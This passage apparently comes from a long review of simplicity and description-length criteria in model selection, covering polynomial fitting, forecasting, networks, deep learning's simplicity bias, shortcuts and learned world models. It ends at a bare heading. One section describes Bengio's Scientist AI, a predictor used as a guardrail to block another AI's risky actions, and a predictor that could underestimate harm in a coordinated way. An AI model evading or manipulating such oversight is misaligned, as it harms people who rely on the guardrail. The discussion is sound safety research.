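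Webb cites a 1995 follow-up by Murphy, which found that preferring small trees worked well when the true rule was simple and preferring large trees worked well when it was complex. Someone who knows roughly how complex the rule is can choose between these preferences, but the training examples alone may not show its complexity. In the trials with the eight-node rule, a four-node tree sometimes fitted all 20 training examples.

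### Choosing the degree of a polynomial

Description length has done best in comparisons with very few data points and a well-designed code. Wallace's 1997 paper *On the Selection of the Order of a Polynomial Model* repeated and extended a comparison by Vladimir Cherkassky and colleagues. For each condition, Wallace generated 1,000 data sets, fitted polynomials of degree up to 20, and used each method to choose among them. The methods included MML, a penalty based on VC dimension, and generalised cross-validation, which approximates leave-one-out by dividing the average squared training error by (1 − p/n)², where p is the number of coefficients and n the number of points.

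The table gives the average squared error on new points. Noise is relative to the strength of the signal, both measured as standard deviations:

| Curve | Points | Noise | MML | VC penalty | Generalised cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared sine | 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| Squared sine | 30 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Squared sine | 100 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 3.1 |
| Logarithm | 300 | 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
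| V shape | 900 | 1 | 0.0029 | 0.0040 | 0.0026 |

A few very large errors account for much of the difference. With 30 points, the median error was 0.0047 for MML and 0.0053 for generalised cross-validation, but the worst errors were 2.2 and 107 respectively. The polynomials with these very large errors passed close to the training points but swung far away from the curve elsewhere. Wallace explains that their coefficients have to be stated very precisely to maintain the fit, which makes their descriptions long.

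Schwarz's criterion, from which BIC comes, counts coefficients and did not give the same protection. Its average error with 30 points was 1.24, higher than that of generalised cross-validation. MML did better because its code included the precision of the coefficients and a rough expectation about their size. Wallace did not tailor that expectation to these curves. He assumed that all the coefficients would be of similar size, but in most of the tests the higher-order ones were much smaller.

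MML did worse than the VC penalty when the noise was so strong that a constant or a straight line was the best choice, and slightly worse than generalised cross-validation when data were plentiful. One of MML's inventors ran the comparison. More importantly, the comparison held out no data. Generalised cross-validation estimates the leave-one-out error with a formula that treats every point as having the same influence on the fitted curve, although points near the ends often have much more. Real leave-one-out refits the curve without each point in turn, including those near the ends, so it might have exposed some of the very bad fits.

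MML's success does not carry over to every small sample. In experiments with other models, Grünwald (2013) found that MDL, a closely related criterion, predicted more accurately than MML estimators on small data sets.

### Forecasting

Forecasters have for decades compared how well simple and complex methods predict real outcomes. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong's 2015 review, *Simple versus Complex Forecasting*, found 97 comparisons in 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods increased forecast errors by 27% on average.

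Green and Armstrong used "simple" to mean that the people who use a forecast can understand how the forecaster made it. This differs from having a short description or low capacity. For example, a plain average of several forecasts is simple in their sense, even though its full description includes every method in the average.

Later competitions gave more mixed results. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, the purely machine-learning entries did worse than a simple average of three standard methods, but the winner combined a standard smoothing method with a neural network and beat that average by nearly 10%. In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart. The winner used many boosted decision trees and beat the best of the organisers' simple benchmarks by about 22%, although more than nine in ten teams failed to beat that benchmark.

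The sales data probably favoured complex methods because they contained thousands of related series. A large model could learn about weekends, holidays and price cuts from all of them at once, which a forecaster with one short series can't do. Complex methods can clearly win, but most of the teams that tried them in M5 would have done better with the benchmark, and they needed unseen data to find that out.

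### Missing links in networks

Good predictions don't always identify the right model. *Consistencies and inconsistencies between model selection and link prediction in networks* (Vallès-Català, Peixoto and colleagues, 2017) compares description length with a prediction test on 25 real networks, including friendships, airports, citations and proteins. It uses four versions of the stochastic block model, which sorts a network's nodes into groups and makes the chance of a link between two nodes depend on their groups. Some versions also allow for nodes with unusually many links.

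They removed 5% of the links at random, fitted each version to what remained, and measured how often it ranked a removed link above a pair of nodes that had never been linked. They repeated this 30 to 150 times per network. In 81% of pairwise comparisons, the version with the shorter description also predicted better. In the other 19%, it predicted significantly worse. On a network of film ratings, for example, the version that allowed for unusually active nodes had the shortest description, but a version without that feature predicted the removed links better.

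A constructed example shows how the prediction test can reject the true model. Suppose a network has many groups, with exactly ten links between every pair of groups. Removing one link leaves nine between its two groups, so the fitted model assigns a lower probability to a missing link there than between any other two groups. It therefore ranks the removed link below most pairs that were never linked. A more complex version that also fits the number of links at each node reduces this difference and scores better, although its extra parameters describe only noise. Leaving a head out of the coin data similarly lowered the estimated probability of heads, on a small scale.

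This is partly a fault of the scoring, which depends only on the order of the predictions. A drop from ten links to nine barely changes the log loss, but it can move a link from the middle of the ranking to the bottom. Vallès-Català and colleagues conclude that people who want to find missing links should use whatever predicts best, without assuming it is closest to the process that formed the network.

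They also found that, in the four networks for which they show results, averaging over many groupings from the simplest version predicted missing links more accurately than the best single grouping from any version. The individual groupings in the average had longer descriptions than the best one.

### Searching for equations

In the most recent comparison, *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) generated 100 noisy points from each of seven known formulas. They then altered each formula at random until they had 100 wrong versions that fitted its points better than the true one. They ranked the candidates by each criterion and recorded the true formula's position.

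Their MDL code charges for the structure of a formula as well as its constants. A formula with 15 parts drawn from six different symbols, for example, takes 15 × log₂ 6 = 39 bits before any constants. The average rank of the true formula was as follows:

| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula |
|---|---|
| MDL | 5.1 |
| BIC | 6.0 |
| AIC, corrected for small samples | 7.4 |
| AIC | 8.9 |
| Bootstrap estimate of prediction error | 31.7 |
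| Training error alone | 61.7 |

MDL's top choices had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new points for six of the seven formulas. For the seventh, its penalty was too severe, so it ranked some accurate formulas too low.

The design favoured strong penalties. Every wrong candidate fitted the training points better than the true formula did, so a criterion was unlikely to select a formula that was too simple to fit. All the criteria except the bootstrap also used the true amount of noise, which a researcher with real data would have to estimate. Soltani and colleagues did not test cross-validation. The most similar method they tested was the bootstrap, which refits each formula to artificial data to measure how readily the formula fits noise. The bootstrap may have done poorly because it used a separate model to estimate the noise.

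Results were less clear on real data. Soltani and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Fitria Ramlan and others, which compared similar criteria on 20 real data sets and found none that was reliable on all of them. Those that stressed accuracy often overfitted, and those that stressed simplicity underfitted. Soltani and colleagues suggest that the assumptions about noise may not have suited the real data, or that the different way of producing candidates mattered.

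The table sets the results side by side. "Code" here includes any penalty or preference for small models:

| Comparison | Data and noise | Did the code suit the problem? | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (Kearns and colleagues) | Under 1,000 examples, 20% noise | Poorly, but overfitting did little harm | MDL, then hold-out |
| Stripes | 1,000 to 2,500 examples, 20% noise | Poorly | Capacity penalty, then hold-out |
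| Stripes | Over 2,500 examples, 20% noise | Well enough by then | All three close |
| Stripes | 6,500 examples, 40% noise | Poorly | Capacity penalty, then hold-out |
| Stripes, new code (Viswanathan and Wallace) | Various noise levels | Yes | MML |
| Added branches (Webb) | 74 to 3,772 cases, real data | No, tree size ignored similar cases | Larger trees, by up to 1.6 points |
| All fitting trees (Murphy and Pazzani) | 20 of 32 cases, no noise | Only when the true rule was simple | Smallest trees for simple rules, slightly larger ones otherwise |
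| Polynomials (Wallace) | 10 to 30 points, little noise | Yes | MML, mainly by avoiding disasters |
| Polynomials | 300 to 900 points | Adequately | Generalised cross-validation, slightly |
| Networks (Vallès-Català and colleagues) | 5% of links removed, real data | Usually | Description length and prediction agreed in 81% of comparisons |
| Equations (Soltani and colleagues) | 100 points, 10% noise | Yes, with the noise level known | MDL, then BIC, with cross-validation untested |
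| Equations (Ramlan and others) | 20 real data sets | Uncertain | No reliable winner |

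## Large neural networks as evidence about simplicity

The models in these comparisons were small enough for someone to count their switches, branches or coefficients. A large neural network can have far more adjustable numbers, called weights, than training examples. It can fit every example perfectly and still predict new cases well. Some people conclude that deep learning refutes Occam's razor. Others think that training follows the razor by leading networks to simple functions. Who is right depends partly on what "simple" means for a network.

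### Networks that can fit anything

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues trained standard image-classification networks on pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. The same networks did well on test images when trained on the real labels.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why this result troubled people who relied on capacity. A low-capacity class could not have fitted the random labels, so the functions a network can reach through training do not form a low-capacity class, even if they are only a small part of what it could express. Zhang's group also switched off the usual techniques for keeping networks simple, and test accuracy on the real labels fell only slightly.

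In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern, now called double descent. As they enlarged a model, its test error first fell and then rose, as the theory of overfitting predicts. The error peaked when the model was just large enough to fit all the training data, then fell again in larger models, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Alicia Curth and colleagues later argued that the second descent disappears for several of the methods Belkin's group tested if one measures capacity properly, but their paper does not cover deep networks.

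A small example shows how extra weights can help. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and an outcome of 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. From (0, 0) it moves in a straight line to (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights (5, compared with 25 for (5, 0)). With a third input equal to 2, the smallest possible sum drops to about 2.8. Gradient descent finds small weights here even though the error measure doesn't penalize large ones, and a larger model allows smaller weights. Belkin explains the second descent similarly. A larger class contains every perfect fit in the smaller class and others, so its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth, which improves predictions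 only if smoother functions predict better.

None of this contradicts the theorems about capacity, because a high-capacity class can predict well on a particular source of data without a guarantee that covers every source. But the theorems can't explain why it predicts well. Suppose 10% of the biologist's labels are wrong at random. A network that reproduces all 10,000 labels has a training error of zero, but its predictions will differ from at least 10% of new labels. The gap between the two errors is at least 0.10 however many photographs there are, so no valid margin can be smaller.

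Sterkenburg and his co-authors use the term "benign interpolation" for when a model fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out how this can happen in simplified models. The fitted function is the sum of a smooth part that predicts well and narrow spikes that fit the noisy points but barely affect predictions elsewhere.

### What random networks compute

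The best experimental case for simplicity comes from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They asked which functions a network tends to compute before it has seen any data. The functions they studied take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. A network with ten layers of 40 units can express all of them.

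The researchers drew the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the function that each draw produced. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string of bits and applied a standard compression measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity. The probability of a function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The network thus had something close to a simplicity prior, although nobody had designed it to have one.

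The steepness of this prior matters because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the ordinary network, the probability of each function roughly halved with each extra bit, which cancelled this growth, so a random draw was about equally likely to give a function at any level of complexity. If the probability had halved only with every second bit, a random draw would have been about a trillion (2^40) times as likely to give a 100-bit function as a 20-bit one.

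Mingard and colleagues weakened the prior by drawing the weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex functions. They trained networks with the original and weakened priors on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The network with the original prior made far fewer errors than the other when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

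In another test, they discarded all functions above a chosen complexity and gradually raised that limit past the complexity of the target. The random learner's error rose steadily, as capacity theory predicts. The error of the network with the steep prior hardly changed, so a strong enough preference among functions can keep error low without a restriction on the class.

This is good evidence because the experimenters changed the strength of the bias and kept the architecture and training method the same. However, they chose the targets. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that all three learners do equally badly when averaged over every target. The experiment shows that a bias towards compressible functions helps with compressible targets. Mingard and colleagues attribute the success of networks to this bias combined with structure in the data.

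Andrew Gordon Wilson made a more general argument in a 2025 position paper, which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss. Wilson thinks benign interpolation needs only a flexible model class, a requirement that the model fit the data, and a soft preference for simple solutions. For example, a soft preference might allow polynomials of every degree but favour small coefficients on the higher powers, so the model could still bend sharply where the data required it, whereas a hard restriction might allow only quadratics. In 2020, Wilson and Pavel Izmailov reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, an older method with a known preference for smooth functions, so the puzzle is not unique to deep networks. Wilson identifies the networks' preference as one for low Kolmogorov complexity and recommends building general-purpose learners around that preference.

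### Bounds for compressed networks

Defenders of simplicity can also point to a theorem, the description-length bound given earlier, which gives shorter rules smaller margins. A network stored weight by weight is far too long for this to help. But researchers can round a trained network's weights, remove those that matter little, and count the bits that remain. For 50,000 images with ten possible labels and a 5% risk of failure, the margins are:

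| Network | Length (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A million weights at 32 bits each | 32,000,000 | 14.9 |
| Almost any network that fits random labels | at least about 166,000 | 1.07 |
| A network compressed to 5,000 bits | 5,000 | 0.19 |

A margin above 1 is useless, since no error rate can exceed 1. The middle row follows because a rule that memorises random labels needs about as many bits as the labels. Compressed length can therefore separate the two halves of Zhang's experiment, which the capacity of the class cannot do. Published bounds of this kind, most of them in a more flexible Bayesian form, give useful guarantees for some real networks. Ebtekar and colleagues count these bounds, including some for large language models, as positive signs, but also cite several negative results on explaining generalisation this way.

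The bound is a poor substitute for a held-out test as a guarantee of accuracy, because the test's margin of error doesn't grow with the network's description length. The bound is interesting because it might explain why the network passes such a test.

### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is one of the most common ways to improve a network's predictions. Musat proves that, for one family of networks, small weights and short programs are closely related. Let K be the length of the shortest program for a function. As K grows, the smallest total weight of a network that computes the function approaches a constant times

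K / log₂ K.

The total here is the sum of the weights' absolute values, or of their squares or another fixed power.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the weights. Each weight is stored to a fixed precision, so its value holds only a few bits. But most possible connections have a weight of zero, and identifying the N non-zero ones takes about log₂ N bits each. N non-zero weights can therefore hold about N log₂ N bits, and a program of K bits needs roughly K / log₂ K of them. Musat shows that a network can store a program this way and then run it. With a suitably chosen penalty on the weights, the best possible network therefore compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code based on the universal prior.

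The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the network applies the same layers repeatedly and has unlimited memory, so that it can run any program. It describes the network with the smallest possible weights, which training may not find. It also concerns ratios for very long programs, so we can't use it to rank two functions whose lengths differ by 200 bits. Zhang's networks generalised without weight decay, although Musat notes that other features of training also favour small weights.

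Musat's results on random weights are less encouraging. If someone draws the weights of larger and larger networks of this type independently from one distribution, either almost none of the networks have small weights or almost none ever produce output. The pattern Mingard and colleagues found in ordinary networks therefore does not automatically carry over to networks that can run any program.

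### Is it still Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think these accounts use "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theorems. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a class of functions, and they hold whether or not the world is simple. The new accounts concern properties of single functions, such as smoothness, small weights or a short program. These properties depend on how the function is written down, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that ties them to good predictions. In their view, calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

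The compression bounds look like a counterexample, since they concern single networks. Sterkenburg and his co-authors reply in a footnote that such a bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the problem. This is only partly right, because once a network has been trained and compressed, its length is measured rather than assumed. If the images are independent draws from one source, the bound then holds without further assumptions and explains why the compressed network's training error is close to its true error.

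The bound doesn't explain why real data can be fit by a network with such a short description, which anyone who trusts simplicity in advance needs to know. It also explains little about fitting noise. If 10% of the biologist's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a network that reproduces all 10,000 takes at least about 4,700 bits to describe, so its margin is at least 0.40, and more photographs do not reduce it. Compression may remove the spikes that fit the noise, but then the bound covers only the compressed network.

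The classical theory also has a gap, which Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate with arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. A learner sees an unknown function map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits, and it maps 0 to 9. The class of straight lines and the class of cubics that begin x³ − 4x² each have 361 members, so capacity gives no reason to start with the lines. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that theory can guarantee against overfitting or against underfitting, but not both.

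Sterkenburg and his co-authors accept that low capacity alone doesn't explain accurate predictions, so both kinds of explanation need a fact about the data. In practice, a high training error reveals a bad low-capacity class, as with the quadratics earlier, while users of a network that can fit anything depend more heavily on held-out data.

One suggestion for the missing fact is that the world is simple, in line with Chen's principle about laws. Sterkenburg and his co-authors find this too general to explain much, and the success of machine learning can't both be the evidence that the world is simple and be explained by that simplicity. Another suggestion is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them.

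A more modest answer covers one field at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward (2025) argue that networks succeed on photographs because natural images have particular statistical regularities, which these networks are well suited to find. Damien Teney and colleagues (2025) report that the simplicity bias of common networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for other tasks, such as learning from tables of records. Both claims resemble Norton's view of comets and footprints, in which facts about the subject explain the success that people credit to simplicity.

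### When more data changes what a network learns

A preference for simple features can also lead a network to rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the training labels but fails when conditions change. For example, a classifier may recognise water birds by the water behind them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* predicts when this will happen by treating a network as a two-part code. If stating a rule takes L bits and encoding the N training labels with it takes ℓ bits per label, the total length is L + ℓN bits. A short, inaccurate rule therefore gives the smaller total when N is small, and a longer, accurate one does when N is large.

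The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below 5 or not. In one set-up, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the label only 75% of the time. The colour rule therefore needs an extra 0.81 bits per label to correct its errors, and the shape rule needs none. If the colour rule took 50 bits to state and the shape rule 2,000 (invented figures), the shape rule would have the shorter total description from about 2,400 images onwards. More data then protects the network against a change in the colours, because it favours the shape rule.

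In another set-up, more training data made a network worse at handling new watermarks. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so encoding each label with the shape rule took 0.61 bits. Each image also carried one of 100 small watermarks. The watermark and colour together determined the label exactly, but a network had to memorise all 100 watermarks to use them. If describing that rule took 10,000 bits, it would give a shorter total description than the shape rule from about 13,100 images onwards. A network trained on fewer images relies on the shape, which still works when the watermarks are new. With more images, it relies on the watermarks instead and fails when they are new.

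Across many versions of these tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, though, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. The experiments also used small networks and artificial images.

The measure of simplicity in this experiment depends on the network. To find the length of the shape rule, the researchers trained the same kind of network on images in which only the shape was informative and added up its early losses, by the sequential method described earlier. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that a network's speed in learning each feature alone predicts which one it will use when both are present, but it doesn't show that networks favour rules that are short in some independent language.

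A test on held-out images from the same source would not have revealed the harm. The watermark rule is right on all such images and the shape rule on 85%, so the test would have favoured the watermark rule, which fails elsewhere. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues the opposite of Occam's razor for problems that have defeated engineers for decades. It argues that a simple solution to such a problem is probably a shortcut, even if it passes a held-out test, and uses a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts in a data set.

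### Shortcuts in step-by-step reasoning

A shortcut can also be shorter than the correct rule when a language model reasons in writing. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training the same six-layer network to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One version read the record of all the steps so far, while the other, a recursive model, read only the part for the current subproblem and passed its answer back.

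They prove that reading the full record only slightly weakens the guarantee for new problems of the same kind. The network can reconstruct the relevant part itself, and this lengthens the description of the correct rule by at most about a constant factor. In their experiment, the full-record version needed more examples but caught up.

A further theorem explains what can go wrong on other problems. Suppose the shortest rule that reads only the subproblem and fits the training data takes 1,000 bits, and the full-record version finds an 800-bit rule that also fits. If the 800-bit rule gave the same answers when it was given each subproblem on its own, it would fit the training data by reading only the subproblem, which requires at least 1,000 bits. So it must get at least one training subproblem wrong when the surrounding text is removed.

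The table gives the percentage of correct final answers on problems with longer solutions. Length is relative to the cut-off used in training:

| Length of solution | Full record | Subproblem only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
| Over 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

The answers are single digits, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. To see what the full-record version had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one, a number from an earlier step always equalled the final answer. When the two no longer matched, the full-record version was right 7% of the time and copied the planted number 93% of the time. The version that read only the subproblem was right 87% of the time.

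The recursive model did better because its designers knew that the answer to a subproblem doesn't depend on the surrounding text, and they hid that text. Its preference for short rules was no weaker, but that preference was now safe because the misleading short rules were no longer available.

### An experiment to separate the views

If simplicity in general explains why networks predict well, a measure of simplicity fixed in advance should predict what they learn easily. Experimenters could test this with pairs of rules whose shortest known programs have the same length in an ordinary programming language. One rule in each pair would vary smoothly with its inputs, and the other might be a parity, whose answer changes whenever any single relevant input changes. The experimenters would count how many examples different types of network need to learn each rule. Similar numbers within the pairs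 would support Wilson's view that the bias is towards low Kolmogorov complexity. Large differences that depended on the type of network would support Sterkenburg and his co-authors, because "simple" would then mean little more than "easy for this network".

Mingard and colleagues used artificial targets, so researchers could also repeat their manipulation on real data from many fields. They would train networks with stronger and weaker simplicity biases, then test each on held-out cases from the same source and on cases collected under different conditions. If simplicity is a general principle, the networks with the stronger bias should do better in nearly every field. Teney's results on images and tables make that unlikely, and the digit experiments suggest that the best strength may differ between the two tests even within one field.

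## Inferring a model of the world

An image classifier mostly handles new pictures that resemble old ones, but an AI system that plans or gives advice also has to predict the effects of actions nobody has tried, where its mistakes can do the most harm. To make such predictions, it needs a world model, an internal account of the states the world can be in and how one state leads to another. Held-out data come from situations already recorded, so they may not test the predictions that matter most. A preference for short laws seems to help where testing can't, because a law that sums up everything seen so far in a few symbols may also hold in situations nobody has observed.

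### Short programs from little data

*Intelligence, physics and information* (Wu, 2020) describes the AI Physicist, a program that searches for such laws. A ball moves through regions with different forces, and the program is given only its successive positions. It must find the boundaries between the regions and, for each region, a law that predicts every position from the previous two. It uses description length to simplify the constants in these laws. Stating a fitted value of 1.4995 to a precision of 2^(−14) takes about 15 bits, while 3/2 takes fewer than 5. If using 3/2 adds only 3 bits of prediction error, the program adopts it. When the true value is 3/2, the simplified law also stays accurate for longer, because a small error in a constant builds up over a long path.

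Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used description length to solve abstract puzzles. Their system, CompressARC, works on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one cell to the right", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and gets two guesses. CompressARC starts each puzzle with a small network of 76,000 random weights and trains on nothing except that puzzle:

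1. The network turns random noise into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid, including the missing answer.
2. The system counts the bits needed to specify the noise and adds the log loss on the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing, whatever its colours.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the noise and the weights to reduce this total, 2,000 times over about 20 minutes.
4. The system reads its answer from the missing grid.

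In one puzzle, the colour of a box depended on its direction from the centre. By the end of training, the noise carried information about where the lines between the boxes ran and which colour went with which direction, which is similar to how a person might state the rule. In some repeat runs, one of these pieces of information disappeared as the total amount of information shrank, and CompressARC then usually failed.

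CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the public training puzzles. A conventional network trained only on the known pairs of each puzzle solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. The two systems differed in both the network and the quantity it minimised, so the comparison doesn't show how much compression contributed. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help them design features of their network, such as treating recoloured, rotated and reflected puzzles alike and shifting a pattern by one cell in a single operation. The total they minimised also leaves out the bits needed to state the weights, and it penalises errors on the known grids more heavily than a strict count of bits would. CompressARC is good evidence that compression can find rules from two or three examples in a language that suits the puzzles, but people chose that language from experience.

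Other systems now do far better on such puzzles than CompressARC, which remains interesting for how little data it uses. LLM Stats lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 95% on ARC-AGI-1. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the annual ARC Prize competition, which uses the harder ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal, which is closer to learning how a world works. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special test set-up.

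### Averaging over short theories

Simplicity has a larger role in Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A Scientist AI would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would generate theories, initially give shorter ones more weight, and then reweight them all by how well they explain the data. Its answers would average over all the theories that remain plausible. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high.

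Averaging over theories can reveal a risk that the shortest theory misses. Suppose two theories fit all of a chemical plant's records equally well, but a 40-bit theory implies that a higher pressure is safe and a 43-bit theory implies that the vessel will burst. A system that uses only the shortest theory reports no danger. Under a simplicity prior, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter theory, so the average gives an 11% risk of bursting, and a guardrail with a 1% limit stops the experiment.

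However, the protection depends on the prior. In a language that makes the alarming theory 10 bits longer, the estimated risk falls to about 0.01% and the experiment goes ahead. No held-out record would reveal the mistake, because the two theories' predictions differ only at a pressure that nobody has tried.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such a system could be safe. Its training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. To be dangerous, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, under assumptions that include such predictors being rare to begin with. The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian posterior, which is the weight each theory has after the data come in. They acknowledge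 that this posterior can be wrong when the prior is bad or there is too little data, so the theorem would not help the plant choose between its two theories.

### Legal turns without a map

If simplicity can't settle such cases, excellent predictions might still show that a system has learned how its world works. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained networks to predict the next turn from a ride's origin, destination and earlier turns. One network learned from shortest routes between pairs of intersections and another from random walks. Each network's top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-route network's routes were the shortest possible.

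Checking whether a program's moves are legal can be a very weak test of whether it has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

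Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection, with the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both, but the networks often didn't. They also sometimes forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. The map they drew from the random-walk network's routes contained impossible streets that ran over other streets. They concluded that the networks were far from recovering the street map.

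In a follow-up, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the networks and found that this conclusion was wrong for the random-walk network. For almost every intersection they found a pattern of internal activity that showed when the taxi was there. They could also usually predict, from the network's activity and a turn, which intersection came next. The table combines both studies:

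| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Score for accepting the same continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes with 10% forced detours | 6% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% forced detours | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Next intersection correctly predicted from internal activity | 23.5% | 89.2% |

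Beckmann and colleagues traced the random-walk network's errors to losing track of its location. Test destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. On long rides, when the destination was still far away, the network's signal for the current intersection weakened, and it sometimes acted as if it were somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test pairs so that they required planning no further ahead than the training rides did, to separate errors in the map from failures of planning.

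The two networks scored nearly the same on ordinary prediction, although only one had a good map. The difference in their maps came largely from the training data. Random walks include many turns that no efficient driver would make, and a network trained only on efficient routes can predict those routes without learning the rest of the map.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict where the planets would be next. On solar systems held out from training, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to much else.

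To test whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and had it predict other forces. They then searched for the formula that best related its predictions to the two masses and the distance. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs.

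These results show that what the network had learned about orbits helped it little with forces. They don't show that it was using five strange laws, because such a search always returns some formula. Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason when they tested networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, and predicting legal moves doesn't require telling such boards apart.

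Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the design of the orbit network was partly to blame. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and started by treating neighbouring intervals as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the network learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and measured how well simple formulas could read different quantities from its internal activity (1 is perfect):

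| Past positions available | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 past positions learned something like Kepler's ellipses, and one given 2 learned something like Newton's forces. The first predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose between them by held-out error would therefore have rejected the one that represented forces better.

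Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. They limited the network to two positions because they knew Newton's equations need only two. That restriction is simple to state, but a scientist facing an unknown law would not know whether to impose it.

### A reporter that repeats what people believe

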